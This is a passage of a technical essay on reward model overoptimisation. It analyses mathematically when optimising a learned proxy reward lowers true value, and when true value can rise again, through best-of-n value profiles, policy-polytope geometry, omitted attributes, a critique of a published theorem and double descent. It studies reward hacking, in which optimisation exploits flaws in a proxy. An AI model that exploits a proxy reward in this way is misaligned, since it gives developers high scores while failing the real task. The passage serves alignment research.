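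They also simulated a less artificial case, a recommender system whose users' tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The proxy was calculated as if tastes were ten times more firmly anchored than they were. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, proxy and true value had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the best proxy score had a true value of 986, while the highest true value among the candidates was 56,539. This is a toy model, but the cause of the error is recognisable. The designers tested the algorithm using wrong assumptions about how users would respond to it.

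Selecting answers by proxy score can push their average true value below the reference average only if the proxy's error depends on true value. If the error is independent, a better answer is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any given threshold, so the average true value of the answers that pass can't drop below the reference average. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* contains a small exact model in which the average does drop below it. The model's proxy favours two rare, low-quality outputs, and selection raises true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10.

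### Policies as points in a polytope

In reinforcement learning, true value can fall without any noise in the reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They consider an agent that moves among a finite number of states by choosing actions, and they describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is then a point, and the possible policies together fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Expected reward is a linear function of the point's position, so the proxy and true value each have one fixed direction in which they rise fastest.

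From a point inside the polytope, the quickest way to raise the proxy is to move straight in the proxy's direction. This also raises true value if the angle between the proxy's direction and true value's direction is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the path meets a face and has to turn. It then follows the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which may lower true value.

A two-dimensional example shows how true value can start to fall. Let the proxy be height, y, and let true value be x + y. Moving straight up raises both. Suppose there is also a sloping ceiling that rises by half a unit for every unit to the left. Once the path reaches the ceiling, gaining height means going left, and each unit to the left adds 0.5 to y and takes 1 from x, so true value falls by 0.5. If the ceiling rose by two units instead, each unit to the left would raise true value by 1. In general,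 true value can fall along a face such as this ceiling only if the angle between the proxy and true value is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that face. Here the first angle is 45 degrees, and the second is about 27 degrees for the shallow ceiling and 63 degrees for the steep one.

This explains why a proxy closer to true value is safer and why the risk grows with optimisation pressure. The proxy's gain per unit of distance can only shrink along the path, so the path meets later faces more nearly head-on and the second angle gets smaller.

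Karwowski and colleagues measured how often true value falls in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones with up to 512 states. In each, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. Across 30,400 data points, true value fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of experiments. Small falls were much more common than large ones.

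More distant proxies produced larger falls and earlier peaks. Falls were slightly smaller for short-sighted agents, which give little weight to later rewards, and the number of states made no measurable difference. Distance explained only about 8% of the variation in the size of the fall, so the size also depends heavily on the particular polytope. The 19.3% figure comes from random rewards in tiny environments, so it can't serve as an estimate for reward models. It does show that a fall is common but not inevitable, even when proxy and true value start out pointing broadly the same way.

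### What the proxy leaves out

True value can also fall because the proxy omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value, limited resources to devote to them, and a proxy that includes only some of them.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If those two start at 1 and the others at 7, true value is 16. Shifting resources towards the proxy first brings all four to 5 and true value to 20, its maximum. If the shift continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the other two reach zero, true value drops to 14.1. As in the polytope, true value falls because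 of a limit that makes further gains in some attributes require losses in others.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the optimiser could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes. Reaching the minimum need not be disastrous, so they add a condition: for any level of true value, the feasible states that reach that level must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute, with some technical assumptions, are enough to meet the condition. When it holds and an omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level.

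The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem applies only when attributes can fall low enough, and in practice they may not be able to. In his example, true value is happiness plus beauty, the proxy is happiness alone, and neither happiness nor beauty can go below zero. Maximising happiness leads to a true value of about 4.25, which is a loss if the world starts with 3 of each and a gain if it starts with 2 of each. The condition holds in both cases.

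The condition is too strong because it excludes any measure of true value with a lower limit. If we compress true value into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the states, the optimiser still ends up in the same inferior state, but the condition no longer holds.

Neth proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, every best feasible state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its minimum, so maximising the proxy always misses the best outcome. Under the stronger condition, Actual Balance, some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and any feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current one. Optimising the proxy then leaves true value lower than it was at the start.

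Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but it gives a developer a concrete question to ask. If a reward model ignores correctness, for example, the developer can ask whether any amount of polish could make up for answers that are as wrong as possible. If not, the proxy will do harm in the long run. Neither version of the argument indicates how much optimisation this takes, and a developer who stops at 10 nats may never reach that point.

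### How each cause shows up in data

For best-of-n, the most direct evidence is the value profile, the average true value at each percentile of the proxy score among the reference policy's answers. Gui and colleagues estimate this profile from a set of labelled answers and use it to signal when a larger n becomes risky. As n grows, best-of-n puts more weight on the top percentiles, so if the profile never falls, average true value doesn't fall either. When proxy errors are independent of true value, the profile keeps rising or levels off if the errors have light tails, but peaks and then falls back towards the overall average if they have heavy tails. If the top few per cent of answers are worse than the overall average, the error depends on true value, and reading those answers may reveal what they have in common.

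Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so the tails of the raw scores are a poor guide to its behaviour. Replacing every score by its exponential can turn a light tail into a heavy one, yet best-of-n still picks the same answers and the value profile stays the same. Reinforcement learning, however, responds to the size of the scores. If the average score climbs at very low KL while the median hardly moves, that is a warning sign, because a few extreme answers must be producing the gain. Capping the scores prevents this, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can do damage where true value has extreme outcomes, as the profits of a trading system do.

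Trade-offs between attributes may not show up in the reference policy's answers, because they begin only when optimisation reaches a limit. Detecting them requires labelling the policy's answers during training, preferably with separate scores for qualities the proxy omits, such as correctness or variety. In the polytope, the proxy also rises more slowly per unit of distance after each turn. A sudden slowdown is therefore a reason to check true value, although many harmless turns also produce one.

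*Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of training and treats a drift towards zero as a sign of over-optimisation. With normally distributed errors, that drift happens while true value is still rising. The paper's other measure is the gain in proxy reward minus a rescaled gain in true reward, where the scale is set by how the two rewards moved together early in training. This measure should stay near zero with normal errors, and it grows when proxy reward rises more than the early relationship predicts. Because it grows whether true reward levels off or falls, true reward still needs to be plotted separately.

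## When true value can rise again under a fixed proxy

### The curve follows from the value profile

For best-of-n, the value profile determines the whole curve of true value, including any second rise. Let r(u) be the average true value of the reference policy's answers at percentile u of the proxy ranking, where u runs from 0 to 1. The winner of n draws lands at percentile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its average true value is

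f(n) = ∫ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The profile stays the same as n grows, and only the weights move. Half of the winners come from roughly the top 0.7/n of the ranking, which is the top 7% at n = 10 and the top 0.07% at n = 1,000. The curve is therefore a blurred copy of the profile, and a larger n corresponds to a point nearer the top of the ranking.

To find where the curve turns, treat n as a continuous number and look at the slope. For a smooth profile, integration by parts gives f(n) = r(1) − ∫ r′(u)·uⁿ du. Differentiating with respect to n then gives

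f′(n) = ∫ r′(u) · (−ln u) · uⁿ du

Since −ln u is positive between 0 and 1, r′(u)·(−ln u) is positive where the profile rises and negative where it falls. The slope of the curve is therefore a weighted sum of the profile's slopes, and the weights shift towards the top as n grows.

A sum of this kind cannot change sign more often than r′ does. Suppose the profile falls up to percentile c and rises above it. Dividing the slope by the positive number cⁿ keeps its sign and turns the factor uⁿ into (u/c)ⁿ. As n grows, this factor shrinks at percentiles below c, where the contributions are negative, and grows at percentiles above c, where they are positive. The rescaled slope can therefore only increase, so it crosses zero at most once.

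The same argument works for a profile with several turning points. If c is one of them, dividing the integral by cⁿ and differentiating with respect to n multiplies the integrand by ln(u/c). This factor changes sign at c, so it cancels one of the integrand's sign changes. Each such step reduces the number of zeros by at most one, because a function can have at most one more zero than its derivative. The curve f therefore has no more turning points than the profile r.

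Mathematicians express this by calling uⁿ a totally positive kernel. A kernel is a function of two variables that serves as a weight inside an integral. Take equally many values of n and u, both in increasing order, and a square table of uⁿ for every pair. The kernel is totally positive if the determinant of every such table, of any size, is zero or more. For a table of two rows and two columns, this means that a higher percentile gains weight relative to a lower one as n grows. *The classification of term structure shapes in the two-factor Vasicek model* (Keller-Ressel, 2019) uses the theory to list the humps and dips that an interest-rate curve can have. It gives e^(xy) as an example of a totally positive kernel, which becomes uⁿ when x is n and y is ln u.

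The general theorem is due to Samuel Karlin. Integrating a fixed function against a totally positive kernel gives a result that changes sign no more often than the function does. If the two change sign equally often, their signs come in the same order. *The EM Algorithm is Adaptively-Optimal for Unbalanced Symmetric Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) gives a version for any bounded function, including one with jumps.

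A second rise in true value under best-of-n therefore requires a profile in which true value rises, falls and rises again as the proxy score increases. Some answers must have both higher proxy scores and higher true value than the ones that exploit the proxy. A proxy can be accurate over most of its range without meeting this condition.

### A profile that gives a second rise

Suppose true value is 0.5 for answers below the 90th percentile of the proxy score, 1 from there to the 99th, 0 from the 99th to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. Most answers are mediocre, 9% are good, about 1% are exploits that score well and are worthless, and one in 10,000 is a good answer that outscores the exploits. The winner of n draws falls below percentile u with probability uⁿ, so adding up the four bands gives

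f(n) = 1 + 0.99ⁿ − 0.5·0.9ⁿ − 0.9999ⁿ

| n | KL (nats) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 17 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.38 |
| 460 | 5.1 | 0.055 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 0.39 |
| 14,300 | 8.6 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.998 |

About two thirds of the winners at the first peak come from the band of good answers, but by n = 460 about 95% are exploits. True value then recovers, though it takes about 14,300 draws to return to its level at 17 draws. A developer who stopped measuring at n = 1,000 would find a true value of about 0.1, and the result would look like a typical case of overoptimisation.

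The slope of this curve is a sum of three exponentials:

f′(n) = 0.0527·0.9ⁿ − 0.01005·0.99ⁿ + 0.0001·0.9999ⁿ

Such a sum obeys a version of Descartes' rule of signs, which Keller-Ressel also sets out. When the terms are ordered by base, the sum changes sign at most as many times as its coefficients do. The coefficients here change sign twice, from positive to negative and back, so the curve has exactly two turning points.

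A profile that goes up, down and up is necessary for a second rise but not sufficient, because the blurring can hide the dip. If the four values in the example stay the same but the boundaries move to the 90th, 95th and 97.5th percentiles, the exploits make up 2.5% of all answers, more than before, yet true value rises at every n. By the time best-of-n selects the exploits often enough to lower average true value, it also selects the better answers ranked just above them often enough to offset the loss.

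How clearly the bands separate as n grows depends on how many times rarer each band is than the one below it. For large n, the winner's distance from the top of the ranking shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the transition from one band to the next has a fixed width on a logarithmic scale. In the first example, the excellent answers are about a hundred times rarer than the exploits, which leaves a wide range of n in which the exploits win.

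### The theorem of Khalaf and colleagues

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that would rule this example out. The theorem covers best-of-n and several related methods, and assumes only that the true reward is bounded and never negative. According to the theorem, average true value then either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point.

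That leaves four possible shapes. In monotonic improvement, more optimisation always increases true value, and in immediate decline it always reduces it. In reward hacking, their name for overoptimisation, true value rises and then falls. In what they call reward grokking, true value falls and then rises, with no earlier rise before the fall. The name borrows from "grokking", a term for a neural network's sudden improvement on new data long after it has fitted its training data.

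The example in the previous subsection satisfies the theorem's conditions, since its true value always lies between 0 and 1, but its curve turns twice. The steps in the profile don't cause this, because rounding them off slightly would barely change the values in the table, and the curve would still rise, fall and rise again.

The error is in how the proof uses Karlin's theorem. Khalaf and colleagues write the slope of the curve as

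f′(n) = ∫ r(u) · (1/n + ln u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

The factor 1/n + ln u is negative below u = e^(−1/n) and positive above it. Since r is never negative, the product r(u)·(1/n + ln u) changes sign at most once, and they conclude from Karlin's theorem that f′ does too. This does not follow, because the theorem requires one fixed function and this product varies with n. Its sign change is at about the 94th percentile when n = 17 and the 99.8th when n = 460. Each n has its own function with a single sign change, which does not limit how many times f′ changes sign as n varies. Integration by parts avoids the problem by replacing the product with r′(u)·(−ln u), which does not contain n.

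The conclusion does hold for a profile that turns at most once. *Unimodality preservation by ratios of functional series and integral transforms* (Karp, Vishnyakova and Zhang, 2024) proves a general theorem that includes this case. The method counts how often the profile crosses each horizontal line, which doesn't require the profile to be smooth. Karlin's theorem then implies that the curve crosses each line no more often than the profile does. If the profile rises and then falls, it lies above any given line over a single stretch, and so does the curve.

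The theorem also covers the idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(λ × score), because that factor is also a totally positive kernel. True value can therefore rise a second time as the penalty weakens only if the profile changes direction more than once. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, so the result is a weaker guide to what a training run will do.

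The main illustration in the paper by Khalaf and colleagues falls within the corrected version. True value there is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which has a single peak at about the 92nd percentile. On a scale where the best possible answer is worth 1, best-of-n averages 0.19 with one draw, peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13, and falls to 0.03 by 1,000. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, searches for the point where the slope is zero and relies on there being only one.

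They also give a rule for telling the four shapes apart, based on the slope of the profile at its two ends. If the profile rises at both ends, for example, the rule predicts monotonic improvement. But a smoothed version of the example above, tilted very slightly upwards at each end, would meet that condition and still lose more than nine tenths of its peak value along the way.

The slope at the bottom of the profile doesn't reliably predict how the curve starts either, because the initial direction depends on the entire profile. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes a model with five possible outputs and a proxy that gives its highest score to a worthless output, which the reference policy produces half the time. From lowest to highest proxy score, the true values are 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 0. The profile rises over the whole bottom half of the ranking, but a second draw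 lowers average true value from 0.31 to 0.18.

### Correct and incorrect answers as two Gaussians

When each answer is either right or wrong, the profile is the share of correct answers at each percentile, and its shape depends on how the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlap. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. In the paper's main example, both groups have normally distributed scores, with mean μc and standard deviation σc for correct answers and μw and σw for incorrect ones.

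Whether accuracy rises at first depends on the mean scores. Going from one draw to two can change accuracy only when one answer is correct and the other is wrong, so accuracy rises if the correct answer scores higher in more than half of those cases. With Gaussian scores, this happens when μc is larger than μw. For large n, the group with the larger standard deviation supplies the highest score, because the maximum of n scores grows roughly as μ + σ√(2 ln n). Comparing the means and the standard deviations gives four phases.

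| | Correct scores vary more (σc > σw) | Incorrect scores vary more (σw > σc) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers score higher on average | Accuracy rises towards 1 | Accuracy rises, then falls towards 0 |
| Incorrect answers score higher on average | Accuracy falls, then rises towards 1 | Accuracy falls towards 0 |

These are the four shapes that Khalaf and colleagues described. Yano and colleagues reproduced all of them in simulations with Gaussian scores.

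For the phase in which accuracy rises and then falls, they estimate the turning point by setting the two typical highest scores equal, which gives

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

They tabulate the means and variances of real reward-model scores, which give a sense of how large n* is. When the reward model RAMO scored GSM8K answers written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, correct answers averaged −2.8 with a standard deviation of 0.70, and incorrect ones averaged −4.0 with a standard deviation of 1.18. The formula gives an n* of about 22. When a small Skywork reward model scored the same answers, the means were 4.2 and 1.1 and the standard deviations 1.38 and 2.30, respectively, so n* is about 280. When that Skywork model scored MATH answers written by Pythia-12B, the two standard deviations were nearly equal, at about 3.1 and 3.3, and n* is more than 10²⁰, so the fall would never show up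 in practice.

These figures describe whole datasets, but the formula applies to one problem at a time, so they are only rough illustrations. The formula also ignores the share of answers that are correct. Yano and colleagues use n* in a rule for stopping early, and describe it as the point where the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one, not as the exact peak of accuracy.

Two Gaussians can never produce a second rise, however one chooses the means and standard deviations. At score s, the logarithm of the odds that an answer is correct equals

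a constant − (s − μc)²/(2σc²) + (s − μw)²/(2σw²)

This is a quadratic in s, or linear if the two standard deviations are equal, so its graph turns at most once. The share of correct answers rises and falls with these odds, so the profile also turns at most once, as does the accuracy curve. If incorrect scores vary more, the parabola opens downwards, and both the lowest and the highest scores belong mostly to incorrect answers.

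### What a third group adds

True value can rise a second time if there is a third group of answers, which are correct and rare and score above the exploits. Suppose half of all answers are incorrect, and their scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Nearly all the rest are ordinary correct answers, whose scores have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. One answer in 10,000 belongs to a group of excellent correct answers, whose scores have mean 10 and standard deviation 1.

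Accuracy is 50% with one draw and about 62% with two, because ordinary correct answers score higher on average than incorrect ones. By n = 1,000, the best incorrect answer typically scores about 6 and the best ordinary correct answer about 4.5. The batch has only a 10% chance of containing an excellent answer, so accuracy is far below 50%. At n = 60,000, the batch contains about six excellent answers. The best of them typically scores about 11, compared with about 8 for the best incorrect answer, so best-of-n nearly always picks a correct answer.

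Even this recovery would end at about 2 × 10¹⁹ draws. Beyond that, the incorrect answers would score highest again because their scores have the larger standard deviation. For a permanent recovery in a Gaussian model, the excellent answers' scores would also need the largest standard deviation. A developer only needs the excellent answers to outscore the exploits at any n the developer could use in practice.

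True value can rise again only if the proxy overrates exploits yet gives still higher scores to a few answers of real quality. That could happen if the score an exploit can earn is capped. For example, a reward model might give confident wrong answers up to 8 points for style but reserve 10 for a confident answer whose steps are all correct. If the same answer can earn points for both style and correctness, the top-ranked answers may well be good. If exploits can raise the score without limit, they will outscore even excellent answers.

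A second rise can also come from ordinary noise. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, where only the mediocre answers have errors in their scores, average true value under best-of-n rises from 0 to about 0.6 at n = 5, then falls to roughly 0.3 at n = 100. It then climbs so slowly that it is still below 0.5 at n = 10,000, so a developer would gain nothing by waiting for the second rise.

### Averages over unlike prompts

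Published curves are nearly always averages over many prompts, and an average can rise twice even if no single prompt's curve does. Suppose half of the prompts have a profile of 0.5 below the 90th percentile, 1 from there to the 99th, and 0 above that. The other half have a profile of 0.5 up to the 99.99th percentile and 1 above it. True value rises and then falls towards 0 for the first half, while for the second half it only rises, from 0.5 towards 1. The average starts at 0.52, peaks at 0.63 around n = 17, drops to 0.27 around n = 530, and then climbs towards 0.5.

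This example still follows the rule about turning points. f(n) is linear in the profile, so averaging the curves gives the same result as averaging the profiles first, and the averaged profile here rises, falls and rises again. But the prompts that lost value here never regain it, and the average recovers only because other prompts improve. Someone who saw the upturn and raised n further would be accepting the loss on half of the prompts.

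*Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing* (2025) sets out a theorem by Quah and Strulovici on sums of functions that each change sign at most once. If the curve for each prompt never rises after a fall, applying the theorem to the curves' slopes gives a condition under which the average over any mix of prompts also never rises after a fall. Wherever a larger n helps one prompt and hurts another, the ratio of the gain to the loss must never increase as n grows.

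The example breaks this condition. At n = 100, each further draw lowers true value on the first half of the prompts by about 74 times as much as it raises it on the second half. By n = 1,000, the first half has lost almost all it will lose, and the gain from each further draw is about 100 times the loss. Choi and Smith (2017), in *Ordinal aggregation results via Karlin's variation diminishing property*, extend this line of work with a condition for sums of single-peaked curves, based on how sharply the curves bend as they rise and fall.

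A mix of easy and hard prompts could plausibly break the condition. On easy prompts, the reference policy produces good answers within a few draws and further search mostly finds exploits, while on hard prompts good answers appear only after thousands of draws. If average true value rises again, it is therefore worth splitting the average by prompt before relying on the rise.

### What the measured curves show

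Neither Khalaf and colleagues nor Yano and colleagues report a measured curve that clearly rises, falls and rises again. The closest result comes from Khalaf and colleagues, who took 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, scored them with a gold reward model, and ranked them with small proxies of 44 million parameters. For some of the proxies trained on comparisons with 25% of the labels wrong, true value fell or stayed level over small and medium n, then rose suddenly at larger n. They named this pattern reward grokking and left its cause for later work.

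By the turning-point rule, that upturn means the averaged profile rises near its top. The proxy might have ranked some very good answers above the mediocre ones, or the average might combine prompts of different kinds. The estimates at the largest values of n also depend on a few top-ranked answers per prompt, although averaging over 800 prompts reduces this problem. Separate curves for each prompt, or a fresh set of answers, would help decide between these explanations.

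Yano and colleagues have data on a similar scale, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems cover school and competition maths, formal proofs and programming. Based on the means and variances of the scores, accuracy should rise and then fall for 71% of pairs, rise throughout for 18%, fall throughout for about 10%, and fall and then recover for only 1.4%.

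These phases describe what happens as n grows without limit, which can be very different from what happens at practical values of n. For each of the four reward models in the paper's detailed table, accuracy averaged over all problems rose at every doubling of n from 32 to 8,192. With the smallest model, it rose from 32.6% to 37.3%. In many of the 71% of cases where accuracy is predicted to fall, the fall may lie beyond 8,192 draws, or the Gaussian model may be wrong about the extreme scores that decide the outcome. For RAMO's scores on correct answers to MATH problems, a normal distribution passed a standard test of fit only 47% of the time, compared with 81% for a more flexible skewed distribution. With skewed scores, the log odds need not be quadratic, and the argument that rules out a second rise no longer applies.

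The table also gives separate averages for the problems on which reward hacking occurred. On these problems, accuracy fell steeply at large n. With the smallest reward model, it fell from 15.8% at n = 32 to 3.7% at n = 8,192. In one series, accuracy rose from 15.7% at n = 32 to 16.2%, dipped to 16.0%, and returned to 16.2% at n = 256, but a dip of 0.2 percentage points is too small to count as a fall. None of the series recovers after its main decline.

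This evidence does not rule out second rises on individual problems, because the table contains only averages. A pool of 10,000 answers is also too small to show whether any one problem has a second rise. If one answer in 10,000 is excellent, a pool contains one on average, but more than a third of pools contain none. Data of this kind would reliably reveal a group of excellent answers only if many problems had one. Gao and colleagues measured averages up to n = 60,000, and these also change direction only once, which suggests that such groups were rare or absent in their setting.

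## How true value changes with the data behind the proxy

Double descent in the fit of a proxy could make true value dip and then recover as the labelled data grows, even if optimisation pressure stays the same. We can calculate the whole curve in a linear model.

### A linear reward with 100 features

Suppose each answer has d = 100 numerical features, which are independent standard normal variables across the reference policy's answers. The true value of an answer with features x is w·x, where the weight vector w has length 1. The developer does not know w but has ratings for m answers. Each rating is the answer's true value plus normal noise with a variance of 0.25. The developer fits a weight vector ŵ to these ratings and uses ŵ·x as the proxy score.

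With fewer than 100 samples, many weight vectors match every rating exactly. The developer chooses the shortest one (the minimum-norm fit), which gradient descent also finds when started from zero. With more than 100 samples, no vector matches every rating, so the developer chooses the one with the smallest squared error. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* derives the test error of this fit, and the same calculation shows what happens when someone optimises the fitted proxy.

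With normal features, the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which reweights answers by e^(λ × score), simply moves the average feature vector from zero to λŵ, at a KL divergence of λ²|ŵ|²/2. A fixed budget of K nats therefore sets λ|ŵ| = √(2K), and the average true value of the optimised answers is

w·(λŵ) = √(2K) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and ŵ. The length of ŵ drops out because the budget fixes how far the policy moves, so only the direction matters. A cosine of 1 means a perfect proxy and a cosine of 0 a useless one.

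| Samples m | Squared error of the fit | Cosine | True value at K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 2.3 |
| 70 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 2.6 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| 98 | 25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 102 | 25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 120 | 1.3 | 0.66 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 3.6 |

True value rises, falls and rises again as the data grows. It peaks at about 69 samples and returns to that level at about 116.

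### Where the numbers come from

Below 100 samples, ŵ is the sum of two parts. One is the projection of w onto the directions that the samples span. With m random directions out of 100, this captures m/100 of the squared length of w on average. The other part comes from fitting the noise in the ratings, and its expected squared length is 0.25m/(99 − m). Noise is as likely to point along w as against it, so it averages out of w·ŵ but still adds to the length of ŵ:

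expected w·ŵ = m/100

expected |ŵ|² = m/100 + 0.25m/(99 − m)

Above 100 samples, the data cover every direction, so the projection is w itself:

expected w·ŵ = 1

expected |ŵ|² = 1 + 25/(m − 101)

The cosines in the table are the expected w·ŵ divided by the square root of the expected |ŵ|². Near m = 100, this ratio of averages is only a rough guide to the average cosine. From 99 to 101 samples, a few fits are so long that the expected squared length is infinite, so the approximation gives a cosine of zero even though the true average is positive.

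The noise does so much damage near 100 samples because each new sample lies almost entirely in directions the earlier samples already span. A sample has a length of about 10, and when the earlier samples span 99 directions, only about 1 unit of that length points in the remaining one. The fit must still match all the earlier ratings, so it can match the new one only by changing the weight in that last direction, and a small error in the rating causes a large change in the weight. After 50 samples, about 7 units of a new sample point in directions the earlier samples don't span, so a much smaller change is enough. After 200, the fit no longer has to match any rating exactly, and the noise largely averages out.

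Extra data can also do harm at finite sample sizes, not only on average over very large datasets. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives the distribution of the error at finite sample sizes and, under certain assumptions, confirms the harm by comparing confidence intervals. The linear example is a mild case because the true value is linear in the features. When a linear model is fitted to a nonlinear truth, extra samples can increase both the systematic error and the error due to noise.

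### Test error and true value turn at different points

The squared error in the table is the average squared difference between proxy score and true value on new answers. Below 100 samples, the error is lowest at about 50, while true value keeps rising until about 69. At 120 samples the error is 1.3, worse than the error of 1 from scoring every answer zero, but optimising this fit gives a higher true value than optimising any fit below the threshold.

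The mismatch arises because squared error also depends on the length of ŵ, which doesn't affect true value under a fixed KL budget. If the developer first rescales each fit to minimise its error, the error becomes 1 − cos²θ, and lower error then means higher true value. Accuracy on pairs of answers doesn't depend on the length either. In this example, a fit at an angle of θ degrees scores the truly better of two answers higher with probability 1 − θ/180, which is about 71% at m = 70 and 56% at m = 98.

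### Pressure and data are separate axes

More pressure never lowers average true value in this example. For any fit with a positive cosine, true value grows in proportion to √K, so going from 2 nats to 8 doubles it even at m = 98, where the proxy is close to useless. An unlucky fit can have a negative cosine, and true value then keeps falling as pressure increases. Best-of-n behaves the same way because the value profile keeps rising when the cosine is positive. True value can therefore dip as data grows without any overoptimisation, and such a dip is no reason to expect a second rise from further pressure.

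Whether the dip appears depends on what the developer holds fixed. Many developers fix the strength of the KL penalty and let the KL vary. λ is then the same for every fit, and true value averaged over the noise is λm/100 up to 100 samples and λ from there on, so the curve has no dip. The long fits near the threshold make up for their poor direction by pushing the policy much further, and at m = 98 the average KL is about 34 times as large as at m = 50. This works in the example because true value stays linear however far the policy moves. A real policy that moved so far would probably produce answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

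### Regularisation removes the dip

The standard remedy is to penalise long weight vectors. Ridge regression minimises the squared error on the samples plus c times the squared length of ŵ, so the fit no longer has to reproduce the noise in every rating. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that with the best choice of c, expected test error never rises as samples are added if the features are independent standard normal variables and the truth is linear, as in this example. The best c is d times the noise variance, divided by the squared length of w. Here it is 25 at every sample size.

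In the proof, the expected error is a sum with one term for each singular value of the sample matrix. Each singular value measures how strongly the samples cover one direction. A term shrinks as its singular value grows, and adding a sample can't make any singular value smaller, so the error doesn't rise. A penalty stronger than the best one also keeps the error from rising, so a developer who is unsure of the best strength can choose a penalty that is probably too strong.

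With the best penalty, the approximate cosine is the square root of 1 minus the squared error, so true value rises whenever the error falls. The cosine is about 0.60 at 50 samples, 0.75 at 90, 0.78 at 100, 0.82 at 120 and 0.91 at 200. The penalty makes a large difference in the middle of this range but little at either end.

The guarantee does not hold for all data. Nakkiran and colleagues give a counterexample with two features. In it, 98% of samples carry a clean rating of one feature, and the other 2% carry a rating of +20 or −20 at random. Even with the best penalty for each sample size, the expected error is slightly higher with two samples (8.18) than with one (8.16), because a single penalty has to suit both a clean feature and a noisy one. Preference data could have the same problem if raters agree on some kinds of prompt and practically guess on others.

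Outside the theorem's assumptions, the evidence is experimental. In an image classifier with 500 random features, a tuned penalty removed the dip that otherwise appeared as the number of examples grew. In convolutional networks, a tuned penalty largely removed the double descent that occurs as model size grows.

Without enough regularisation, there may be more than one dip. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear regression can have several error peaks when training examples depend on one another, as they do when a dataset contains several altered copies of each example. Preference datasets often contain many comparisons for the same prompt, so a developer probably can't predict where a dip would be by counting parameters and comparisons.

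### Reward models with more comparisons

Experiments on reward models show a simpler pattern. Gao and colleagues trained proxies on different numbers of comparisons and measured the gold score at a fixed optimisation pressure of n = 1,000. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance, and optimising them barely raised the gold score. Above that, proxies of every size improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster.

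The 2,000 mark does not behave like an interpolation threshold. True value was low below it and rose above it, with no earlier peak. An interpolation threshold should also come later for models with more capacity, but the mark was roughly the same for small and large proxies. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be specific to the setup.

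They also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whether that loss was reached with more data or a larger model. The linear example predicts this for fits rescaled to minimise their error. Without rescaling, it predicts that fits with the same error can differ in robustness. The fits at 70 and 129 samples both have a squared error of 0.90, but their cosines are 0.61 and 0.73.

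Aouad and colleagues measured the effect of data over a wider range. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had a 4-billion-parameter model write 600 answers to each. They paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt, and their gold model labelled each comparison. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so the smallest one covered only two prompts.

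For each proxy, the researchers tried many values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward. This peak grew roughly as √log M, where M is the amount of data. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation between datasets, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. A straight line in log M explained 99.0%. The difference between the √log M and log M fits was not statistically significant for this proxy, but it was for the larger ones. Returns diminish quickly under either fit. Multiplying the data by 500 raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6.

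The same pattern appeared when they replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. It also held when random label noise reversed about a third of the comparisons, although the fits were slightly looser, at around 95% to 96%.

### The bound behind the square-root-log law

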